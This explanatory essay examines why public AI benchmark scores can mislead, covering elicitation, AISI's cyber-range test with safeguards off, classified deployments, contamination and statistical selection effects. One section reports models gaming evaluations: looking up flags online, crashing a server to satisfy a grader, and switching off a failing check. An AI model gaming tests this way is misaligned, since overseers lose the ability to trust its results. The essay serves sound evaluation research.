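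A stronger model can need less help with one task and benefit more from it in another, which makes a general rule hard to find. Two of Anthropic's tests with games show both patterns. Earlier Claude models struggled with *Pokémon FireRed* even with help from extra software, whereas Fable 5 finished it using only screenshots. In the card game *Slay the Spire*, however, a memory file improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's. These are launch examples, which a company picks because they are impressive.

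### Further training and expert help

Further training changes a model's weights, so strictly speaking it produces a new model. But it still limits what public scores show, because a company or government can train a released model on data that public testers don't have. Anyone with enough computing power can do this if the model's weights are downloadable. Otherwise, it depends on whether the developer offers a training service. Even AISI often lacks the access to train models further, and it says that it may underestimate what they can do for this reason. It also doesn't always build a special scaffold or use as much computing time as would help.

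The security firm Armadin offers an example of what further training might add. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, co-founder David Slater says the company's AI agents surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, through additional training and human expertise. Armadin sells AI red teaming, in which AI agents attack a customer's systems to find weaknesses, so it has a commercial interest in persuading people that its agents are strong and that public tests are inadequate. Slater gives no scores and doesn't say which models the company started with, so outsiders can't tell how much the training and the experts each added.

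It is also hard to tell how much expert help improves a model's performance, because most studies measure how much the model helps people. AISI found that non-experts who used leading models to write a laboratory protocol had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable one, compared with people who had only the internet. Anthropic says that its protein specialists sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5. Both results suggest that a person and a model together can do things that a test of the model alone won't record, but neither compares the pair with the unaided model. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5 matched or beat skilled people at the protein work when it had the right software but no human assistance, so the experts may have added little in that case.

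### The test of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

In December 2026, AISI published a test run under conditions very different from those of public use. The test used Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated computer network for testing attacks) that represents a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), AISI built the range with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no deliberate weakness for models to find.

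AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, without human help, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. A technical fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. For GPT-6 Astra, the medians were 42.6 hours and $429.

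A smaller token budget alone could have reversed the result. At least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs used 73.1 million tokens or more, so those successes would have been failures under a cap of 50 million. Testers have a financial reason to set such caps, since at $168 per run, five attempts at each of 100 similar tasks would cost $84,000.

Several conditions made the network easier to attack than a well-run real one:

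- AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards.
- The range had automated protection but no human or AI defenders who could respond to an attack.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They still had no login details, but AISI compares their position to that of an attacker who already has a foothold.
- One Windows security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation.

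The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services or real users. That gave the models fewer systems to search, but also fewer possible ways in. The lack of internet access probably held the models back, and AISI says better scaffolds, larger budgets or a human guide could improve the results. It calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". That floor applies to networks under similar conditions, and active defenders on another network might still stop the same models.

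The model behind the public GPT-6.2 Astra is very likely capable of this kind of attack. If the public version scores badly on a hacking test, its safeguards are a more plausible explanation than a lack of skill. The model's capability isn't quite certain because AISI tested a pre-release version, from 10 to 13 November (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*), and the final model may differ slightly.

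The same user can't infer that the public version would carry out such an attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched the model with tighter safeguards than the tested version and offers a more permissive version only to approved security users, whom it still monitors. The test also doesn't show how easily someone could get past the public safeguards. That is hard to estimate from OpenAI's refusal rate for GPT-6 Astra, because a long attack needs many successful requests, but an attacker can rephrase the ones that fail.

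The test also doesn't show that the model could break into a real company's network from outside, or avoid detection once inside. AISI plans to test with two separate versions of the range, one that starts outside the network and one that starts with a foothold inside it. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

### Saturation

Better elicitation can't help once a test runs out of difficult tasks. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Since no score can exceed 100%, the measured shortfall has a ceiling of its own:

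A − P ≤ 100 − P

If the best released model scores 98 out of 100 on a test, the best unreleased model can score at most 2 points higher, even if it can do far harder work. On a saturated test like this, the gap between released and unreleased models will therefore look small, however large it really is.

The two Astra models saturated Zero Energy the first time it was used. AISI had spent five months building it, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected it to last much longer. Perfect results from so few runs could also hide a real difference in reliability. A model with a true success rate of only 78% would still succeed 12 times in a row about once in 20 tries. Time and cost still revealed a difference that the success rates did not. GPT-6.2 Astra needed little more than a third of the time and money that GPT-6 Astra did.

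Shorter cyber tasks are also becoming too easy. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing lab Irregular, reports that the model's average success rate on individual network-attack tasks was 100%, against 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks that involve finding and exploiting software flaws, the scores were 100% and 85%. Neither set of tasks can measure how much more a stronger model could do. The two models scored 52% and 51% on tasks about avoiding detection, which leaves plenty of room to measure improvement. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. AISI's network was also hardened, but the model started there with extra access from the setup error, which may explain some of the difference in results.

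Replacing the tasks can make a benchmark useful again. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* describes OpenAI's results on ExploitBench, another test of attacks on software flaws. The model scored 100% on the original and 39% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The new flaws may be harder, or the model's training data may have included some of the old ones. Either way, the rebuilt test can measure further progress, which the original can't.

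Slater says Armadin had concluded by the last quarter of 2025 that public cyber benchmarks were "totally saturated". Armadin's interest in that conclusion is a reason for caution, but AISI similarly warned in April 2026 that ranges without defences would soon fail to separate the strongest models. Slater also thinks the public benchmarks test only the most basic skills and are far from showing whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. He wants new tests to use realistic systems and longer attacks, and to record how much effort or money each success takes.

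## What is known about AI systems on classified networks

The US government has named the companies whose AI it is putting on classified networks, but not the models. According to *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the War Department) announced agreements on 1 May 2026 with SpaceX (which now includes xAI, the maker of Grok), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The announcement, the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, covers networks at two security grades, Impact Levels 6 and 7, and gives no model versions or test scores. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) reports that Level 6 holds information classified up to secret and that it was unclear how the department would use the new tools.

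Spending records contain little more information. Jack Poulson explains in a newsletter that the Pentagon makes many of its AI deals through a type of agreement exempt from disclosure on the government's spending website. The news site The Intercept had to sue to obtain more than 400 pages of contract papers, which Biddle (2026) describes in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. Many are heavily redacted, and only one contract, with OpenAI, concerns classified networks.

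### Government versions of commercial models

Anthropic has described its government models in the most detail. In November 2024 it joined the data company Palantir and Amazon Web Services to supply Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reports. In June 2025 it announced Claude Gov, custom models that only people working in classified environments can use. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) cites a person familiar with the models as saying they could work at the top secret level.

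Anthropic lists four differences between Claude Gov and its public models. It says Claude Gov refuses less often when users give it classified material, and better understands intelligence and defence documents, certain languages and dialects, and complex cybersecurity data. The company gives no scores, so outsiders can't tell how large the improvements are. It also doesn't claim that Claude Gov was better at mathematics or programming than the public models of the time.

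In 2026 the military began to replace Anthropic's models. Anthropic wanted contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused and, in the dispute that followed, declared the company a supply-chain risk. Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers by 10 September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said that people using Palantir's Maven, a military data system, liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found Grok much faster than either. Michael offered no measurements, and he was defending a decision that the department was also fighting over in court.

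OpenAI says it has not loosened its safeguards for the military. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud service on which the company runs its own safeguards, and rules out "guardrails off" models. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. OpenAI also says that other AI companies have reduced or removed safeguards for national security customers. OpenAI competes with these companies, but Anthropic's own description of Claude Gov gives the claim some support.

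The Pentagon very probably asked OpenAI for a model that refuses less, and the two sides probably agreed to some work on special models. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) quotes a contract document that defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models for national security work with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the document was a draft and that it rejected the wording. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract and later said it was not the final version. The contract for classified networks has a section on testing and refining Mission Models, with the same heading as in that document, but the government redacted all of its text. Outsiders can't check how often those models refuse.

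### Three claims about secret strength

People who say that classified systems may be stronger than public ones could mean any of three things:

- An agency has a secret model that is stronger than any known one.
- An agency has a known model, or a close relative of one, and has connected it to secret data and tools.
- An agency has tested a known model and kept the results secret.

Only a secret model would add to A − B, the part of the shortfall that comes from untested models. Secret tools could add to B − P, the part that comes from test conditions, if they help with the tasks on the test. A secret test result adds to neither, because testing a model doesn't change how capable it is. Outsiders in that case lack information about a model they already know.

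Access to classified data could make a model much more valuable to an intelligence analyst without changing its score on any public benchmark. A model that can read classified satellite reports will answer questions about a missile site that the public version can't, but the reports won't help it with a programming test.

Training on secret data is a borderline case, because it produces a new model from a known one. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (*Mind the Gap*, 2024) describe AI companies working with militaries to train commercial models further on military data, and argue that models built for one narrow military purpose are more effective for that purpose. Their argument is a reason to expect better results on the military task, but not on tests of general ability.

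A model that refuses fewer requests can also score higher without being more skilled, as the blocked requests in Fable 5 showed. On a test of intelligence analysis, a government version that accepts questions containing classified material would outscore an otherwise identical public version that refuses them.

### The Mythos tests

The best-reported case of AI on classified systems is a secret test of a known model, Mythos. On 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed this account to General Joshua Rudd, head of the NSA and US Cyber Command.

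Twelve days later, an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a more modest account (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had run the tests together through Project Glasswing, the programme that gave selected partners access to Mythos. The model found certain vulnerabilities within hours, but the official said this didn't mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

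A vulnerability is a flaw that might help an attacker. To break in, the attacker also needs a way to reach the flaw and a working way to exploit it, and often has to combine several flaws. It is unclear from the official's wording whether Mythos exploited the flaws later, or at all. The two accounts also differ in scope, since Warner spoke of almost all classified systems and the official gave no proportion.

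If Warner's version is right, the public cyber scores of that spring badly understated what Mythos could do. AISI was then still testing models on ranges without defences, whereas classified systems are supposed to be among the best protected anywhere. But how far the scores understated it would depend on how much help Mythos had and how secure the systems were. Classified networks are normally separate from the internet, so the testers probably had to give the model a starting point inside, or a copy of the software. A mediocre attacker might be able to break into old software on an isolated network, and nobody has said how a human team or an earlier model did against the same targets.

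If the official's version is right, public information about Mythos needs little correction. Anthropic had already held the model back because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, and such a model should find flaws in any large set of systems. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and leaders wrote to the government that month that the Mythos models were "quite good" at this work but "not uniquely good". The signatories wanted the government to lift restrictions on Anthropic's newest models, so they had a reason to play down the danger.

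The official's version is safer to rely on, because Warner was passing on someone else's information in a brief remark, and "broke into" is an easy simplification of "found ways that might let an attacker into". But the official may have had a motive to play down the finding, since agencies don't like to advertise weaknesses in their own networks. Both accounts concern a model that Anthropic had announced and described in public, so neither is evidence that the government has a stronger model of its own.

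Even a dramatic secret result may soon add nothing to what is publicly known. In December 2026, less than six months after Warner and the official spoke, AISI published its test in which two OpenAI models repeatedly took over a hardened network, with safeguards off and some extra access at the start. Outsiders no longer need the Mythos tests to know that AI can do something like this.

### Two precedents from cryptography

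Governments have been years ahead of public science before. In the 1970s, Western intelligence agencies knew of at least two major advances in cryptography that academic researchers had not yet made.

The first was public-key cryptography. In older systems, two people who want to exchange secret messages must first share a secret key. With a public-key system, anyone can encrypt a message with the receiver's published key, but only the receiver has the private key that decrypts it. James Ellis, at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, had shown by 1970 that this was possible in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and in 1974 another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, worked out how two people could agree on a secret key over an open line. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea and a key-agreement method in 1976. Ron Rivest,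 Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman reached essentially the same method as Cocks in 1977. GCHQ had made little use of the discovery and did not acknowledge it until 1997.

Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for longer. It is a way to attack a cipher by encrypting pairs of messages with chosen differences and studying how those differences affect the output, which gives clues to the key. IBM researchers knew of it by 1974, while designing the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard, and the NSA knew of it too. After talks with the NSA, IBM kept the method secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it around 1990, and Don Coppersmith of IBM confirmed the earlier discovery in 1994.

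These cases show that a secret lead can last from a few years to about sixteen, and that public experts may not notice it. The second lead did leave public evidence. Biham and Shamir found that the standard resisted their attack much better than similar ciphers did, because its designers had prepared for it. Earlier tests could have shown that the cipher was strong, but not that its designers knew an attack that would break others. But when Mitsuru Matsui published a different attack, linear cryptanalysis, in the early 1990s, the standard had no special protection against it, which suggests that the designers hadn't known of it.

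The precedent is weak evidence about AI models. A few mathematicians made these discoveries with very little equipment, and an agency could keep the result in a safe, whereas a leading AI model takes huge numbers of chips, a great deal of electricity and a large expert staff. The known cases are also a biased sample, because people write about secret leads once they are revealed but rarely about fields in which agencies were level with the public or behind it.

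The precedent is stronger for methods. An agency could find a better scaffold or a cheaper way to train a model and never publish it. A mathematician at Anthropic has already used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and a similar model might help a small agency team find a new attack on a cipher. The team could keep the attack secret, as IBM did.

### Why classified systems may lag

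The Pentagon's dealings with AI companies suggest that it has nothing better of its own. Its prototype contract with OpenAI was worth up to $200 million over two years, far less than the additional $20 billion that a startup founder interviewed by Field and colleagues thought a leading developer had to raise every year. Michael told Vincent and other reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake, because soldiers would have suffered if that model had fallen behind the frontier. Intelligence agencies also used Anthropic's model to test their own most sensitive systems.

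None of this rules out a secret government training programme. Officials wouldn't reveal one in passing, and public contracts don't show classified budgets. But a programme on that scale would have to buy chips and hire researchers in the same markets as the companies, and keep thousands of people quiet. The strongest secret models are much more likely to belong to the companies.

Security approval and procurement can also leave agencies with old models. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for unclassified work, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and officials said ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow. *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026) reported a later target for ChatGPT. Both models arrived on 31 August, nearly nine months after the first announcement, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise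 genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) mentions months of security testing.

The model inside a product may be newer than the product's delayed arrival suggests, because the Pentagon could have updated it along the way. Under the lag formula, an agency's model that is six months behind the best public one would have less than a third of that model's time horizon if time horizons double every 3.6 months. If the best public model's time horizon is 27 hours, the agency's would be about 8.5 hours.

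Besides using old models, agencies may lack good tools. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. On GenAI.mil, this official had no API, no way to build agents and no access to email. This is one person's rough impression, and it concerns unclassified work. The account also fits poorly with the War Department's statement in May that staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on the platform, though perhaps some staff have tools that others lack. If the official is even roughly right, a government user can get less from a model than the public tester who scored it.

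But classified networks don't always get new models later than unclassified ones. By Michael's account, Maven's users had moved off Anthropic's models months before September and had already tried newer versions of ChatGPT, which had reached GenAI.mil only ten days earlier. The age of the models on GenAI.mil, which is unclassified, is therefore a poor guide to the age of those on classified networks.

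Agencies can also get early access to models, because the executive order of June 2026 lets developers volunteer a model for government vetting up to a month before release. At the recent rate of progress, a model one month ahead would have a time horizon about 1.2 times as long. Access for vetting doesn't mean that soldiers or analysts can use the model in their work.

Better access wouldn't guarantee better results either. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI has no clear record of success in military use, and that its supporters rely on perception instead of showing that it is fit for a particular purpose. They wrote before most of the systems described here were in service, but their objection still applies to Michael's remarks about Maven, which cover what users liked and how fast the models were, not whether the answers were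 right.

Almost all of this evidence is American. Other governments may have different arrangements with their AI companies, and they face the same uncertainty about American systems. Hickey (2024) argues in *The GPT Dilemma* that states can't be sure what a rival's model can do, especially after further training on specialised data. Even a perfect public benchmark score for the original model would leave the effect of that training unknown.

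### How much weight the possibility can bear

Readers of public scores can mostly ignore classified systems when judging AI's ability in mathematics, programming and general reasoning. Military data is of little use for these tasks, public models rarely refuse them, and any stronger secret model would most likely belong to an AI company. The gap between unreleased and released models is a much better-supported reason to think public scores are too low.

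Cybersecurity is different because agencies can have permission to use models that refuse less, and they may know of unpublished software flaws. A known model could do far better in their hands than the version the public can test. Tests without safeguards, such as AISI's, already show part of that difference. How much the agencies' own tools and knowledge add is still unknown, and the Mythos reports are too vague for an estimate.

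The possibility of a secret lead deserves the most weight in code-breaking, where agencies have held such leads before and must keep a success quiet to keep using it. Public failure to break a cipher is therefore only weak evidence that no agency can. But a secret method might be a human discovery or an AI-assisted one, so it wouldn't necessarily mean the agency had a stronger model.

A classified version of a model is probably more useful than the public version for intelligence analysis and rare languages, because it can work with documents that the public version is never given and because Anthropic adapted Claude Gov to this work. The evidence doesn't establish that it is more capable in general. For surveillance and targeting, agencies may rely on narrow systems that have little in common with a public chatbot. Standard language-model benchmarks don't test that work, so their scores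 don't show how good those systems are.

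## Errors that make public scores too high

Public scores can also be too high. The test questions may have been in the model's training data, or its developer may have trained it for that kind of test. The model may cheat during the test, or someone may publish only the highest of several results. Faulty marking can lower the same score, so the final score may be too high or too low overall.

### Questions the model has already seen

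Contamination occurs when test questions or answers are in a model's training data or the model can access them during the test. Developers train language models on much of the public internet, so a public benchmark can end up in the training data by accident. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, cite an early sign of this: GPT-4 solved all ten easy problems from before 2021 on the programming-contest site Codeforces, but none of ten recent ones.

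A developer can also train towards a known test without using its questions, by having the model practise on similar tasks or keeping whichever version scores best. The score then overstates how well the model does on other kinds of work. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, studied 26 benchmarks and listed 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users. One is letting developers run the test as often as they like, since they can see after each run which changes raise the score. They also note that publishing the questions helps other researchers repeat a test but makes contamination more likely.

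### Opposite errors in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has well-documented errors, some that make scores too high and others that make them too low. It consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model has to change the code to solve each problem, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI released this version in 2024, after experts removed faulty problems from a larger set. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI advised developers to stop reporting scores on the benchmark.

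One reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem, for up to 15 turns each, to find out what they remembered. For some problems, each model could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem's wording. GPT-5 had access to the answers and might have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks. The experiment shows that all three models had seen some of the benchmark, but it didn't measure how much this raised their scores.

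The other reason was faulty marking. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The most common flaw was a test that required a detail the problem didn't mention. In one case, a correct solution would fail unless it named a function "get_annotation".

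About 82 of the benchmark's problems, or 16.4%, are flawed. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so a skilled model with no inside knowledge had little room to improve.

However, GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which added 6.2 points to its score. The tests for one of them required a parameter called "edit_only" that the problem didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. Some of the other 30 successes may have been good guesses, and memory may also have helped with ordinary problems, so 6.2 points is only a rough estimate of the effect of contamination.

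The same flaw can cause both errors. If a test requires a name that the task doesn't state, a skilled model that has never seen the original fix fails, while a model that remembers the fix passes. The score alone doesn't show which happened.

### Cheating during a test

Some models find the answers during the test. NIST considers this a particular problem in tests of agents, because agents can run programs and sometimes use the internet. At the end of 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that it had searched its own past test records for cheating. It used an AI tool to find suspicious cases, and people confirmed the cases where the cheating succeeded.

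One of the tests was Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges from past competitions, in which a model must find a secret piece of text called a flag. Many competitors had published their solutions online, and CAISI found that two OpenAI models had solved challenges by looking up these solutions, GPT-5 three times and o3 once. CAISI found no other model that had done so.

Models can also satisfy an automatic grader without doing the intended task. On CVE-Bench, a model must attack a server through a particular software flaw, and one way to succeed is to make the server stop responding. GPT-4o crashed the server by flooding it with random data instead of using the flaw. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini was supposed to fix a bug that made a check in the code fail, but it switched off the check.

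Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, give the share of test records in which cheating led to success:

| Benchmark | Main form of cheating | Share of records |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Looking up flags and solutions online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looking up newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Switching off checks | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's own version | Crashing the server | 4.8% |

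These figures are lower bounds because the search may have missed some cases. They also combine results from several models, so cheating may have raised one model's score by more than the average. But a model that looked up an answer might have solved the task without it. For the models CAISI tested, cheating probably raised scores slightly on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified and by more on CVE-Bench.

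Newer models may cheat more successfully. GPT-5 found flags online more often than the older o3. Failed attempts at cheating were much more common than successful ones. On Cybench, every model tried to guess a flag at least once, but none guessed correctly.

### The luckiest of several equal models

Even if every score is fair, the highest one is likely to be too high. Suppose that k models have the same true success rate μ, and that each score has an independent random error with standard deviation σ. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the expected top score is

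μ + σ × c(k)

Here c(k) is the average value of the largest of k random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0 for one model, 0.56 for two and 1.54 for ten. With a true success rate of 60% and a σ of 3.5 points, as in the earlier 200-question example, the results are:

| Number of equal models | Expected top score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 |
| 2 | 62.0 |
| 10 | 65.3 |
| 27 | 66.9 |

Each model's score is right on average, but choosing the highest score also means choosing good luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

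The last row uses 27 because Meta privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before a release and published only the best. On Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, entered identical copies of a model there and got different scores. A developer could therefore raise its published score by entering the same model twice and keeping the better result.

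Picking the top scorer usually inflates the score less when the candidates are variants of one model than when they are independent models, because variants tend to fail on the same questions. If the errors of any two variants have correlation ρ, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured this correlation in 12 families of public models and found a median of about 0.71. At that value, the excess for 27 equally able variants falls from 6.9 points to 3.7. Real variants also differ in ability, so picking the top scorer can still be sensible, even though its score is probably too high.

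The same problem affects rankings of models from different developers. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, examined a SWE-bench Verified leaderboard from February 2026 with 173 entries. They repeatedly ranked the entries on random samples of the benchmark's tasks and measured how much higher each winner scored on the sample than on the full test. After adjusting for the smaller samples, they estimated that the leading score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high. The top 13 entries were too close to separate reliably.

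An error of 0.9 points is small compared with the gaps that unreleased models may create, but it matters for claims of progress. The top score on that leaderboard rose 13 times in 2025, seven of them by less than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated error in the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and the largest was on a test with only 50 tasks. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving the error requires about four times as many tasks.

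To check their method, Xu and colleagues ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

### Correcting two biases at once

The same kind of luck can distort attempts to measure how much public scores leave out. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 16 benchmarks, running each model ten times on every question. They wanted to know how well a system could do if it always sent each question to the model most likely to solve it.

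Scores for single models understate what a system that chooses among several models could do, because different models solve different questions. But choosing the model with the best record on each question overstates it, because some models did well in their ten runs by luck. Fowler and colleagues therefore calculated how the result fell as they included more runs, and fitted a curve to estimate where the result would level off with unlimited runs. As a check, they built a statistical model that estimates each AI model's chance of success from the question's difficulty and topic.

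The best single model on each benchmark scored 82.4% on average. Choosing a model for each question raised this to 89.4% before the correction and 88.8% after it. Luck therefore accounted for less than a tenth of the apparent gain on average. On the programming test BigCodeBench, the best single model scored 35.8%, and the correction lowered the combined score from 53.6% to 49.1%. Luck accounted for about a quarter of the apparent gain on that test.

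Even the corrected 88.8% is an upper bound, because no real system can identify in advance which model will do best on each question. The paper's subtitle makes the stronger claim that benchmarks miss 82% of model performance. That number is the average fall in the error rate when all 21 models answer every question ten times and a perfect, free judge picks out any correct answer. On a multiple-choice test such as GPQA Diamond, 210 answers would almost always include the right one even if the models were guessing. The 82% is therefore weak evidence of what people could achieve with these models on questions they can't already answer.

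### Open-weight models on public and private tests

If contamination and training towards the test raise public scores, models should look weaker on questions that developers can't see. Ihle (2026) compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones on nine public and eight private benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* describes the method Ihle used, which sets score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and counts the months between when the first closed model and the first open one reach each threshold.

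In May 2026, open models were about 8 to 10 months behind on private tests but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Ihle suggests that developers of open models filter out test questions less thoroughly, train more towards public tests, or both. The newsletter Interconnects also presumes that the leading Chinese developers of open models focus slightly more on benchmarks than their American closed-model rivals. But it calls the Chinese models strong and rejects the idea that overfitting to benchmarks explains their reputation.

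The comparison has several weaknesses:

- The private and public tests cover different abilities. All three reasoning benchmarks are private, so open models may simply be further behind in reasoning.
- Some private tests may favour closed models. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems, and developers of closed models receive the ARC-AGI questions through their own APIs.
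- Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose technical faults can lower the scores.
- On Humanity's Last Exam, a public test, the open models' results came from public or self-reported sources, which may make the public gap look too small.
- Claude Opus 4.7 made the first decisions about which data points to include, and people overruled some of them.

An earlier estimate from Epoch AI, based on its combined index, put the average lag at only three months. According to Ihle, the gap has grown since early 2025, which may explain part of the difference between the estimates. Public tests probably make open models look closer to closed ones than they are, but by an uncertain amount. The comparison also can't show how much too high any score is, because an error that raised both groups' scores equally wouldn't change the gap.

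### What private questions fix

Private questions make it much harder for a model to memorise the answers from the internet or for a developer to train on the exact test. But Truong and colleagues point out that a tester who uses a company's API has to send the company the questions. The company could store them and train on them, so testers need to replace private questions regularly.

Keeping a test private doesn't prevent the other errors. CAISI's version of CVE-Bench included private tasks, yet it had the highest rate of successful cheating in the table. The winner's curse affects private tests too, because it comes from random error. A developer can still enter many variants of a model and publish only the best result.

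Private questions can also make faulty marking harder to find. Anyone can inspect a problem in SWE-bench Verified and argue that its tests are unfair, but only the owner of a private benchmark can check its problems this way. The owner may also have a conflict of interest. Truong and colleagues give the example of Scale AI, which runs private leaderboards and supplies training data to AI developers. They recommend keeping the questions and answers secret while publishing what the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. Outsiders could then judge the design, though they would still have to trust the owner about individual questions.

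### Why the errors don't cancel out

Errors that make public scores too high don't necessarily offset those that make them too low, because they concern the model that someone tested, while much of the understatement concerns models that nobody outside the developer could test.

In an invented example, a released model scores 70 on a public benchmark that includes leaked questions, but it would score only 60 on new questions of the same kind. An unreleased model, the best in existence, would score 70 on the new questions. The published score happens to match the best existing model, but a company that relied on it when buying the released model would overestimate that model by ten points. If the tester replaced the leaked questions, the public score would fall to 60, ten points below the unreleased model's score, although neither model had changed.

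Low token caps and refusals are different because they can lower the tested model's own score. They could offset contamination or cheating in the total, but the results for individual tasks would still be wrong. If a model refuses ten hacking tasks that it could have solved and looks up the answers to ten that it couldn't, its total is correct, but anyone who used the results to judge which attacks it could carry out would be wrong about all 20 tasks.

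## How outside evaluators test unreleased models and what they may publish

Better questions and fairer marking make a public score more accurate, but they can't reduce A − B, the part of the shortfall that comes from untested models. To measure that part, an outside evaluator needs access to an unreleased model or its results. Developers decide who gets access and for how long, and they usually have some control over what the evaluator publishes.

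### Forms of access

In a pre-deployment evaluation, an outside body tests a model before its release. METR's publication list, *Updates*, includes two such evaluations from 2026, of GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. The evaluator typically gets an early version of the model through an API and runs its own tasks on it. The resulting score is for a model that the public can't yet use, tested under conditions that the evaluator chose. Once the model launches, the score is for a public model, and the developer may already have a better one.

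Time is the main constraint. METR needs one to two weeks for a time-horizon test, but AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra over four days in November 2026. At a median of 15.4 hours per run, AISI could have fit only about six runs back to back, so it must have done some of its 12 runs in parallel. Parallel runs don't shorten the review needed when a task breaks or a model may have cheated, because a person has to read the records. When the test period is short, evaluators probably cut back on this review first.

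If a developer has no plans to release a model, it may never undergo a pre-deployment evaluation. In January 2025, METR argued that testing before release does not adequately manage risk, because models can be dangerous while only their developer has them.

An evaluator who gets a version without safeguards can tell whether a model is refusing a task or is unable to do it. AISI's result on the Zero Energy network depended on this kind of access. The main drawback is the added security risk, because criminals would like to have the evaluator's key. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys in March and had tried but failed to reach internal data in May. The stolen key gave access only to public models, and METR believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive, but the theft of a key to an unreleased model without safeguards would have been much more serious.

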